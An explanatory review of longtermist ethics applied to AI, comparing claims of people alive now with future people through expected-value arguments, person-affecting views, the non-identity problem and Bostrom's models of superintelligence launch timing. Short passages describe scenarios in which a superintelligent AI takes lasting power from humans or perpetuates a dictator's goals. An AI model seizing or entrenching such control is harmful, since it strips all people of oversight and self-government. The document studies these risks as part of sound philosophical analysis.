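# Present generations and the far future in long-termist plans for AI

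## What is being weighed: people alive now and people who may live later

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty cover a few decades, perhaps a century, but longtermists think that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). Many of them regard advanced artificial intelligence as the most powerful means anyone has of influencing that future, since it might end human history, determine how the world is run for ages to come, or eliminate disease.

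Some longtermists therefore want to fund research into AI safety, some want to slow AI development, and some want to press on despite the danger. People alive today would bear some of the burden of any of these plans, while those who stand to gain include many people who do not exist yet. The dispute is over whether such plans sacrifice or use living people for the sake of future people.

### The terms

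"Present generations" means everyone alive now, a little over eight billion people. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the far future as everything from about a hundred years after a decision onwards. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, use the same threshold for decisions about developing or deploying an AI technology. These definitions leave a gap that includes much of what people ordinarily mean by "future generations", such as their grandchildren. A child born in 2040, for example, is not in the present generations, and most of that child's life will be over before the far future starts. Some writers on AI doubt that nearly everyone alive now will be dead by then. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that AI-guided medicine could halt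 ageing, in which case some people alive now would live to see the far future.

Weak longtermism is the view that the long-term future is one key priority, possibly among others. Strong longtermism is the view that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Greaves and MacAskill split the strong view into two claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our options are, and deontic strong longtermism is the claim that they are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. The first claim could be true and the second false, because the option with the best results might involve breaking a promise or hurting someone.

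Neither claim is about every decision. Greaves and MacAskill defend the axiological one for what they consider the most important decisions facing anyone today, which are how a society spends its money, how an individual spends money, and which career an individual chooses. Longtermists have not settled how much more widely the view applies. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form, which the standard arguments support, from a more expansive one, and leave open which is more plausible.

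Arguments for these views usually rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result of an action by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a coastguard crew can either save ten people for certain or take a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving two thousand on another ship. The expected value is ten lives for the certain rescue and twenty for the gamble, so a crew that goes by expected value takes the gamble, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to treat small chances. The disagreement matters a good deal here because any one plan often has only a tiny chance of changing the far future.

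An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. It leaves out outcomes that may be about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world.

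Present generations also have a large stake in reducing the risks from AI. In October 2026, the AI safety researcher Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. This is one person's estimate, but if the true figure is anywhere near it, someone who cared only about people alive now would have strong reasons to want that risk reduced. A plan that protects the far future therefore does not necessarily leave people alive now worse off on balance.

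Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Longtermists single it out because its effects might last. Greaves and MacAskill describe two scenarios. In one, a superintelligent system takes power from humans. In the other, an authoritarian leader gets such a system first, uses it to crush all rivals, and hands control to an AI successor built to share the leader's goals. They think the new order in either scenario could last as long as civilisation does. Clarke and Whittlestone add that lasting effects could also be good. For instance, eliminating all disease would make every later period better.

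An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI of a given level of capability will arrive. The arrival date affects how many people alive now will experience the harm or benefit. Most of them will still be alive if superintelligence comes in five years, but few will be if it comes in eighty.

### Whose good counts

How much weight a plan should give to later people depends partly on whether creating a happy person is in itself a gain. On a person-affecting view, it is not, because outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this view by saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On an impersonal view, the good of people whose existence depends on our choices counts as well.

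In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how a person-affecting utilitarian should view sudden human extinction. He estimated that it would cut an average of about 40 years from the lives of the six billion people then alive. He placed this enormous loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, at least on the assumption that nobody then alive would survive to enjoy a civilisation spread across the stars. Total utilitarianism, the best-known impersonal view, holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. A total utilitarian would also count the lives of everyone who would have come later, perhaps over millions of years, so the deaths of people now alive would be a very small part of the total loss.

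The phrase "will exist anyway" does not extend the person-affecting view to most people in the far future. There will presumably be people in the year 2400 whatever we do, but different choices now will lead to different people existing then. This is the source of what philosophers call the non-identity problem.

M. A. Roberts sets out the problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, and conception even a split second later would very probably have produced somebody else. Large policies change when and with whom a great many people have children. In the standard example, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a community can conserve certain natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for people over the next two centuries and much worse after that. But the people living in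 the depleted world would almost certainly never have existed if the community had chosen conservation, because couples and moments of conception would have been different. If their lives are poor but still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Most people think something was wrong with depletion, but it is hard to say what if anything bad must be bad for someone.

A decision to build superintelligence this decade, or to ban it, would also change where people work and whom they meet, so within a few generations the population would consist of different individuals. Suppose building it leads to a harsh regime in the year 2400, under which life is bleak but still worth living. The people living under that regime could not truthfully say that we had made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. In a 2003 footnote, Bostrom concluded more generally that,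 on a person-affecting view, our present actions will typically not affect any future person's level of well-being.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Many drop the person-affecting idea and judge outcomes impersonally, but the total view then leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who are all thriving. Others argue that we can wrong or harm a person without making that person worse off. A few accept that choices like depletion are not wrong. This uncertainty does not apply to people already alive, because their identities are fixed and a policy can make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

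### How a plan for AI can cost the living something

One way is by diversion, when money and attention go to the far future instead of present needs. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, gives a stark example. Someone could spend $1 billion on making superintelligence safe, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or use the same money to help many people now with near certainty. Greaves and MacAskill put the average cost of saving a life with malaria bednets at about $4,000. If that cost held for the whole sum, $1 billion would save about 250,000 people. If the donor funds safety research instead, the complaint on behalf of any who die of malaria is that help went elsewhere, not that the donor attacked them.

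A plan can also delay benefits that living people need. The signatories of an October 2025 statement, described in the Future of Life Institute's press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can proceed safely and strong public support. Employees of AI companies have since made a milder request. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, so that society has the option to "buy time". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported this as a call to slow down, though the signatories ask for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now.

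Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would soon bring cures, each year of delay would mean losing some of those lives, though nobody knows what share. But delay can also protect people alive now. Human extinction is among the dangers that worry the people behind the 2025 statement, and it would first kill those already living. Present generations may therefore prefer a pause that makes the technology safer, up to a point. Beyond that point, their interests conflict with those of later generations, because people who are old or ill now would do better to accept the risk, while further waiting would benefit people not yet born.

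The remaining way is to impose risk on living people for the sake of a later benefit. Something like this is recommended in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* by wolajacy (2026), a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum where people debate AI safety. It argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom that drives AI forward, that progress would be difficult to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a company or government acted on this, everyone alive would bear the risk, including those who think the benefit is not worth it. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects on his own behalf. He is 58, and he writes that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone on the race to superintelligence, and so on Häggström's chances of reaching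 65.

People alive now may receive some of the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In that comparison, the patient who takes the risk is also the one who may recover. If the benefits of AI arrived only after everyone now alive had died, people today would face the same odds of disaster with no chance of benefiting.

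People who object to one of these losses may accept another. In 2003 Bostrom asked how long a total utilitarian should be willing to delay settling space in return for more safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would lose only a small fraction of what a civilisation spread across them could achieve, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A total utilitarian who accepts this argument will tolerate almost any delay that improves safety, and will refuse to take extra risk just to settle space sooner.

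Someone who counts only existing people cannot wait like that, because the people who count would be dead. They have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and they may accept a gamble that the total utilitarian turns down. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, works through this outlook. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he writes that he would not argue that it is the correct stance, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Others care most about how a harm comes about. They might tolerate a charity that funds AI research ahead of bednets, yet insist that nobody may gamble with their lives without asking them.

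When the claims of living people and later people conflict, which should come first? And if a government, company or donor puts the future first, does that wrong anyone now alive? Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could think that the future matters more in total and still hold that certain ways of serving it wrong the living, for example by treating them merely as means, in Immanuel Kant's phrase. Someone could also put the living first and yet think that a donor who chose safety research over bednets wronged nobody, because no particular person had a claim on the money.

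## The case for giving the far future priority

A donor who funds AI safety research instead of bednets lets people die whom the same money would have saved. Greaves and MacAskill defend that choice. They argue that so many people may live after us, and a few of our options improve those people's prospects by so much, that the most good we can do for the far future is many times the most we can do for this century. They published the argument as a working paper in 2021, and a version of it appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves co-edited.

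Their claim about value is that, in the most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after the first hundred years than during them. They judge each option by its prospects at the time of choosing, whatever happens later. Their proof sets aside any option that does net harm in the near future, but this is a weak safeguard for people now alive because they measure benefits and harms against a baseline in which the money is wasted. A donor who passes over bednets therefore does no near-future harm in this sense.

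### How many people may live later

In a simple calculation, Thornley supposes that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10¹⁷ (100 quadrillion) lives. A 0.1% chance of it amounts to 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives in expectation, or about 12,000 for each person alive today.

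Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. The extra ten zeros come from space settlement and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). They use figures from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimates that a biological civilisation could have 10²⁷ lives over its history if it filled the solar system, and 10³⁶ if it filled the Milky Way. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the solar system therefore adds 10²⁴ expected lives. Pessimism about human survival makes little difference to a total this large, since a 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow would only halve it.

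The number is easy to distrust because the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously determines it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this and repeat their calculations with two lower figures. The first, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system and no chance of anything bigger. The second, 10¹⁴, is for a civilisation that stays on Earth for a million years.

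The number of future people matters only if a life in the distant future counts as much as a life now. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, assume that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. In an early draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider discounting well-being by 1% a year instead. If a steady population lived on for ever, the first hundred years would then hold about 63% of the total value. A life a thousand years away would count roughly one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, and the argument would fail. Hardly any moral philosophers accept such a discount. Some defend a degree of partiality towards our contemporaries, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible version is strong enough to change the result.

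### Whether we can do anything for them

Most effects of an action become impossible to foresee long before a thousand years have passed. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for exceptions, where the world could settle into either of two very long-lasting conditions, one much better than the other, and where something we do now changes the odds. Extinction is the clearest case, because it is permanent and humanity may last for ages if it survives.

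Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is asteroid detection. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would let us reduce that danger by 5%, through deflection, bunkers and food stores. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion.

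With 10²⁴ expected future lives, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion is worth about 3.3 trillion lives. If asteroid detection achieves that cut for $1.2 billion, each $100 saves about 280,000 lives, which Greaves and MacAskill round to 300,000. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. By this estimate, asteroid detection is more than ten million times better, although nearly all the lives counted in its favour belong to people who would otherwise never exist.

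"The Case for Strong Longtermism" puts the chance of extinction from a pandemic this century at 1 in 22,000, and assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that risk by a hundredth. That is a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million, or roughly 200 million lives per $100. For AI, it assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would also lower that risk by a hundredth. That is a reduction of 1 in 100,000, or a trillion lives per $100.

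| Expected lives per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only AI safety does more good than bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI, whereas astronomers have counted asteroids. They chose 0.1% as a cautious figure for the risk, since surveys of experts had tended to give 1% to 10%, and the 1% reduction is their own estimate. Accepting the argument therefore requires either believing in a very large future, if one trusts only the well-measured case, or trusting the guesses about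 AI, if one expects a small future. Some critics accept neither, because they doubt that anyone can predict such effects or think that such small chances should not decide what we do.

Counting only people alive today, a 1-in-100,000 cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion of them saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100. That is about a third of what bednets achieve. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, at the bottom of the expert range, the figure rises to 0.08, about three times better than bednets. So anyone who puts the risk above roughly 0.3%, and accepts the other assumptions, can prefer AI safety to bednets for the sake of present generations alone. The far future would still affect how much they should be willing to spend beyond what the benefits to present generations justify.

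Greaves and MacAskill also argue that if none of these projects looks good enough today, society could pay for research into which ones would work, or put the money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. To answer this argument, a sceptic has to show that nobody will ever find a good opportunity.

### Superintelligence and the value of extra lives

On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never being born, so most of the lives in the table no longer count. This is one reason why Greaves and MacAskill single out superintelligence. If an AI system, or a dictator with AI's help, takes lasting control, a vast population may still live afterwards, and our choices now would affect how well or badly it lives. A ruling AI could copy itself, would not age and could monitor all of society, so its original goals might persist as long as civilisation. Someone who sees no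 loss in lives that never happen can still want the lives that do happen to go well, and so can someone who sees no gain in preventing extinction because they expect the future to contain more misery than happiness. The future population might consist almost entirely of AIs, though, in which case the argument depends on whether AIs' lives can go well or badly at all.

Thornley writes that steering AI in this way is important on all plausible moral views. That is true only if certain person-affecting views are implausible, because a good AI ruler and a bad one would govern different people (the non-identity problem). Philosophers who hold a "wide" person-affecting view avoid this problem by matching each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger and comparing how each pair fares. Those who hold a "narrow" view refuse to compare populations made up of different people, and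 Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views for that reason. But the person-affecting utilitarian whom Bostrom described in 2003 in effect holds a narrow view, and would not be persuaded by this argument.

Other people agree that new lives can add value but deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of people. Average utilitarians, for example, rank outcomes by average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or add any number of new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian adds the new people if there are enough of them. An average utilitarian always helps the existing ten billion, because that raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 leaves the average below 1.5 however many are added.

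This changes once the average includes everyone who has ever lived, counting animals that can feel. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and they think the average well-being of a background population made up mainly of small animals is probably close to zero. If it is exactly zero and those mammals are added to the example, raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 adds ten billion units of well-being, spread over 6.6 × 10¹⁷ lives. Creating ten billion new people at 1.5 adds fifteen billion units and hardly changes the number of lives to divide by, so the average utilitarian prefers creating the new people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, the rankings given by average utilitarianism approach those of a view that adds up lives, counting each new one as a gain if it is better than the background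 average. They prove similar results for several egalitarian theories.

How much this helps the case for survival depends on guesses about the background population, the beings our choices cannot affect. If the universe is full of thriving alien civilisations, the background average could be high, and adding ordinary happy people would then make things worse. An average utilitarian could also refuse to count the background population, though Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. Their theorems cover only theories that rank outcomes by how many beings have each level of well-being, regardless of who those beings are. On a person-affecting view it matters who they are, so the results give people who put the living first no reason to change their minds.

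### Speed and safety

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds can run on computers. By this reckoning, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could do.

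Bostrom nevertheless put safety first, claiming that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. That figure is sound if a settled civilisation would last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate, and the acceptable delay is longer when the danger is greater. If a delay raises the chance of such a civilisation from 50% to 51%, the expected value rises by a fiftieth, so the delay can last almost 20 million years. If the civilisation would last only a million years, the same percentage point would still justify a delay of about 10,000 years. A ten-year pause in AI development gives up one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so a total utilitarian should welcome it if it reduces existential risk by more than about 1 in 100 million.

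The calculation is incomplete because it treats delay only as lost time. Greaves and Tarsney note that the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so waiting also reduces how much a civilisation can ever settle. They also say that Bostrom offered only minimal argument for putting the probability of settlement ahead of its speed. The loss of galaxies can hardly matter for a pause of a few years, but a delay of ten million years would need a separate calculation. In a total utilitarian's sum, the years of life that people alive now might lose to a pause are negligible.

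### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to get from the value of our options to a duty. They argue that if some options have far better effects than all the others, and choosing one of them requires comparatively little personal sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint, then we ought to choose one of them. They think that giving money to make AI safer or to prevent pandemics meets all three conditions, so people deciding where to give ought to give to these causes.

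The principle is moderate. Someone who accepts it can still hold that torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child. It requires only that minor personal freedoms give way when enough is at stake, as many people think they do in wartime. Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices. They answer that governments plainly ought to act on climate change, even though most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, whose identities climate policy will alter. Another objection is to adding up tiny benefits to many people. They reply that the duty to vote or to fight in a just war seems to rest on such benefits. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

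The duty is clearest for someone who has a fixed sum to give away, or a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics. Greaves and MacAskill are less certain about how much a person should give in total, or what share of public money should go to the far future, but they think rich societies are far from the limit of what morality could demand. They deny that the argument would justify atrocities. Even if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, they say, that does not justify the guillotine, because constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. The second reason is a prediction, so a planner who became convinced that only a crime could save the future would have only the moral constraints as a reason not to commit it.

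The condition about personal cost counts only what the person choosing sacrifices, so it doesn't protect anyone else alive now. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bednets gives up very little. A child who goes without a net may die, but her death is not a sacrifice by the donor, and on most views a donor who fails to provide a net violates no serious constraint. Her death therefore counts only when the effects are compared, and there the number of future people far outweighs it. Opponents of aggregation think she may have a claim that no such number can outweigh.

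The argument also does not cover a company that rushes to build superintelligence for the sake of later generations, because rushing would expose everyone alive to a risk of death, including people who have not agreed to it. Many people would say this violates a serious constraint. If it does, the third condition fails and the company needs some other justification. *Astronomical Waste* does not provide one, because it puts safety ahead of speed.

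### How much effort the far future could claim

Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument for longtermism establishes less than many longtermists believe. In their view, it supports minimal longtermism, the claim that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to the existential risks from technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Expansive longtermism also claims that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, that far-future effects determine which option is best in nearly every decision anyone makes, and that all this would probably remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's output already went to improving the far future.

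They find few convincing projects beyond reducing technological risk. Investing money for later altruists to spend looks promising, and so does space settlement. Faster economic growth may only bring us sooner to a plateau we would reach anyway. Better values or institutions might do enormous good, but people have been competing to change these for thousands of years, and there is no obvious way to make an improvement last.

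The claim that far-future effects matter most in nearly every decision has some odd implications. An expensive breakfast leaves you with less to save, which very slightly slows economic growth. That might very slightly change the far future, and with enough lives at stake, the change could matter more than the breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney call this kind of reasoning suggestive but inconclusive.

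The claim about resources bears most directly on present generations. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model in which society divides its output between present consumption and reducing existential risk. Returns to each are logarithmic, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Society starts by spending about $1 billion a year on reducing risk, or 0.001% of world output. The ideal share is about 0.25% if an extra dollar spent there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does ten thousand times as much. The higher share would leave each person roughly $3,570 a year to live on. Because the model divides consumption equally, this would still be a large raise for someone who now lives on $500 a year, and the rich would bear the cost.

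Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply very high spending in this model. On their smallest estimate of the future, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. If cash for the poorest did as much good as bednets, the ideal spending would be half of world output. On their main estimate the ratio is 40 trillion, and the model would leave all of humanity about $10,000 a year in total to consume. Nobody proposes spending that much, the model is not meant for extreme sums, and Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for logarithmic returns far from conclusive. Still, a longtermist who relies on the trillion-lives figure cannot assume that the ideal spending will be small. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best far-future projects.

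Greaves and Tarsney describe two ways a society devoted to the far future might turn out. In the bleak one, most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and go without much healthcare, because treating the sick costs more than it contributes to survival. In the other, extra spending on the most direct safety projects soon stops being useful, and the best remaining ways to protect the future are good government, education and prosperity, which people alive now want anyway. They find the bleak version somewhat less plausible, mainly because real people would burn out or rebel. That is a reason to expect such a society not to last, but it would not comfort the people living in it. They add that someone who finds these demands excessive should reject the duty to bring about the best outcome, and need not change their view of which outcome is best.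 But they think that if the bleak society were the best outcome, some movement towards it would probably be warranted.

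## The case for putting existing people first, and what it implies for building superintelligence

A person-affecting view leaves out nearly all the lives in Greaves and MacAskill's totals. Someone who holds such a view can accept every probability in the calculations and still think that preventing extinction saves about eight billion lives, the number of people now alive, rather than 10²⁴.

### Why creating a happy person might not be a gain

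Suppose a couple who would make good parents decide not to have a child. The child would probably have been happy, but hardly anyone thinks the couple has let somebody down, because nobody is missing out on that life. If they already had a daughter and let her die of a treatable illness, she would lose decades she would have enjoyed. Person-affecting views accept this difference. They hold that happiness is worth promoting because it matters to the people who have it, and that when someone is never conceived, there is nobody for that to matter to.

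Another argument for putting existing people first is that total utilitarianism would allow them to be replaced. Suppose a government can either save a million citizens from an epidemic or fund policies that will lead to slightly more than a million extra births, and the new people would gain as much happy life as the citizens would lose. Grief and disruption aside, total utilitarianism recommends the births. A total utilitarian can answer that in practice there would always be grief and disruption. But most people would object to letting the million die because of what happens to those people, and the total view treats their loss as fully compensated by the happiness of others. The same reasoning would allow a somewhat larger or happier population of digital minds to replace all of humanity. A few people in the debate about AI want AIs to replace us, and Häggström calls them "successionists".

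The philosopher Johann Frick compares making people happy to keeping promises. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Similarly, we may have a reason to make any person who exists happy, but no reason to create people just so that there are more happy people.

Putting existing people first need not be selfish. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper points out that people who give much of their lives to doing good sincerely hold such views. It is not obvious that creating happy new people is the altruistic thing to do while others are suffering.

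### The trouble with leaving possible people out

The non-identity problem is the best-known difficulty. A narrow person-affecting view gives us no reason to prefer a flourishing world in the year 2400 to a bleak one, because different people would live in each. A wide person-affecting view does give us a reason, and it can still be neutral about whether anyone lives in 2400 at all. But anyone who adopts the wide view must give up the original argument's claim that every bad outcome has a victim, since nobody in the bleak world has lost anything they could have had.

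Miserable lives pose a further problem for the view that a possible child's happiness gives no reason to create it. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live for two years in constant pain. Nearly everyone thinks they have a strong reason not to conceive. Philosophers call the combination of these two claims the asymmetry, and anyone who accepts it must explain why a possible child's pain matters to the decision when its happiness doesn't. The usual reply is that a miserable child, once born, has a complaint, whereas if a happy child is never conceived, no one exists to have one.

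The asymmetry may imply that nobody should have children. Every child has some chance of a terrible life, and the asymmetry may count that chance against having the child while giving no weight to the much larger chance of a good life. The view also seems to favour extinction, because some of the people who live after us will certainly be miserable. Its defenders can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones but never give us a reason to create people. It would then be permissible either to have an ordinary child or not to, as most people believe, but the rule looks designed to give that answer.

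The philosopher John Broome raised a more technical objection. Suppose that adding a person with a decent life is exactly as good as not adding her, and that adding the same person with an excellent life is also exactly as good as not adding her. Then her decent life and her excellent life would be equally good, which is false. A defender can reply that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good, much as neither of two very different careers has to be better than the other. But then a policy that makes existing people slightly worse off and also adds many new people may no longer count as worse than doing nothing, because the additions make the two outcomes hard to compare. Creating people would then cancel a loss to existing people, even though the view was supposed to give it no weight.

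Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offers a simpler test in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. Suppose everyone became infertile but would otherwise live happily until they died. Habryka is confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. On a view that counts only the well-being of existing people, little is wrong with it. A person-affecting view that also counts what existing people want fits the politicians' judgment better, because many existing people want children or want humanity to go on.

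### Giving possible people some weight

Many people give possible people some weight, but less than existing people. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has defended a view of this kind, on which we have reasons to care about particular people who exist and more general reasons to want good lives to be lived. Saving a life therefore matters more than creating one, but creating a good life still counts for something.

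How much this protects existing people depends on how many future lives are expected. Suppose a possible life counts for a millionth as much as an existing one. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ expected lives, possible people would together still count as much as 10¹⁸ existing people, more than a hundred million times the present population. On their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, possible people would count as much as 100 million existing people, or a little over 1% of the present population.

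If the living are to keep their influence however large the future may be, they need a fixed share of the decision. One model for this is a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory a person takes seriously has some seats and the delegates bargain. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament, so he thinks it is worth working out what the view implies for superintelligence, although he does not endorse it as the whole truth.

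### Launching now or never

In his paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He sets aside "arcane" matters such as aliens, theology and the moral status of digital minds, and leaves the impersonal analysis to future work, which he admits in the forum version "might never get done".

The first model allows two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom estimates that people alive now have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life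 expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

If launching superintelligence had exactly a 97% chance of killing everyone at once and a 3% chance of letting them live for many centuries, life expectancy after a launch would be 42 years, slightly more than without one. But hardly anyone would live for about 42 years, because that figure is an average of the two outcomes.

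The general formula allows for changes in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%, and if it becomes ten times as good, to 99.7%. These changes are small because the limit was already so high. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and makes it no better, the limit falls to 33%, so most of the tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that AI will more or less stop ageing.

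According to a footnote in the paper, x can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. One forum commenter pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. Many people would agree, but a model that counts years of life cannot represent that difference.

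### Waiting for safety research

In reality, a launch could be delayed while researchers make the technology safer. In the second model, safety work reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, and people keep dying at the ordinary rate until the launch.

Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work lowers that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would then cut the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch and lived for centuries. That loss is also about two percentage points, so the gain and loss from waiting nearly cancel, and the best wait is short.

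Bostrom's formula for the best wait, t*, is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, equal to −ln(1 − g) if it falls by a fraction g each year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best course is to launch at once. It follows that the launch should come when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was to begin with. That is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3% if it halves every year.

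| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

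These values come from the forum version of the paper, except for 31.4 years, which corrects a misprint that a commenter found by rebuilding the model. The waits are longest when safety research is slow but not useless, because research that achieves nothing isn't worth waiting for and research that works quickly doesn't require a long wait.

A 3% discount rate moves the best launch date later. Each year of life counts about 3% less than the year before, which reduces the value of living for centuries far more than the value of the next few decades. The date moves earlier if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now.

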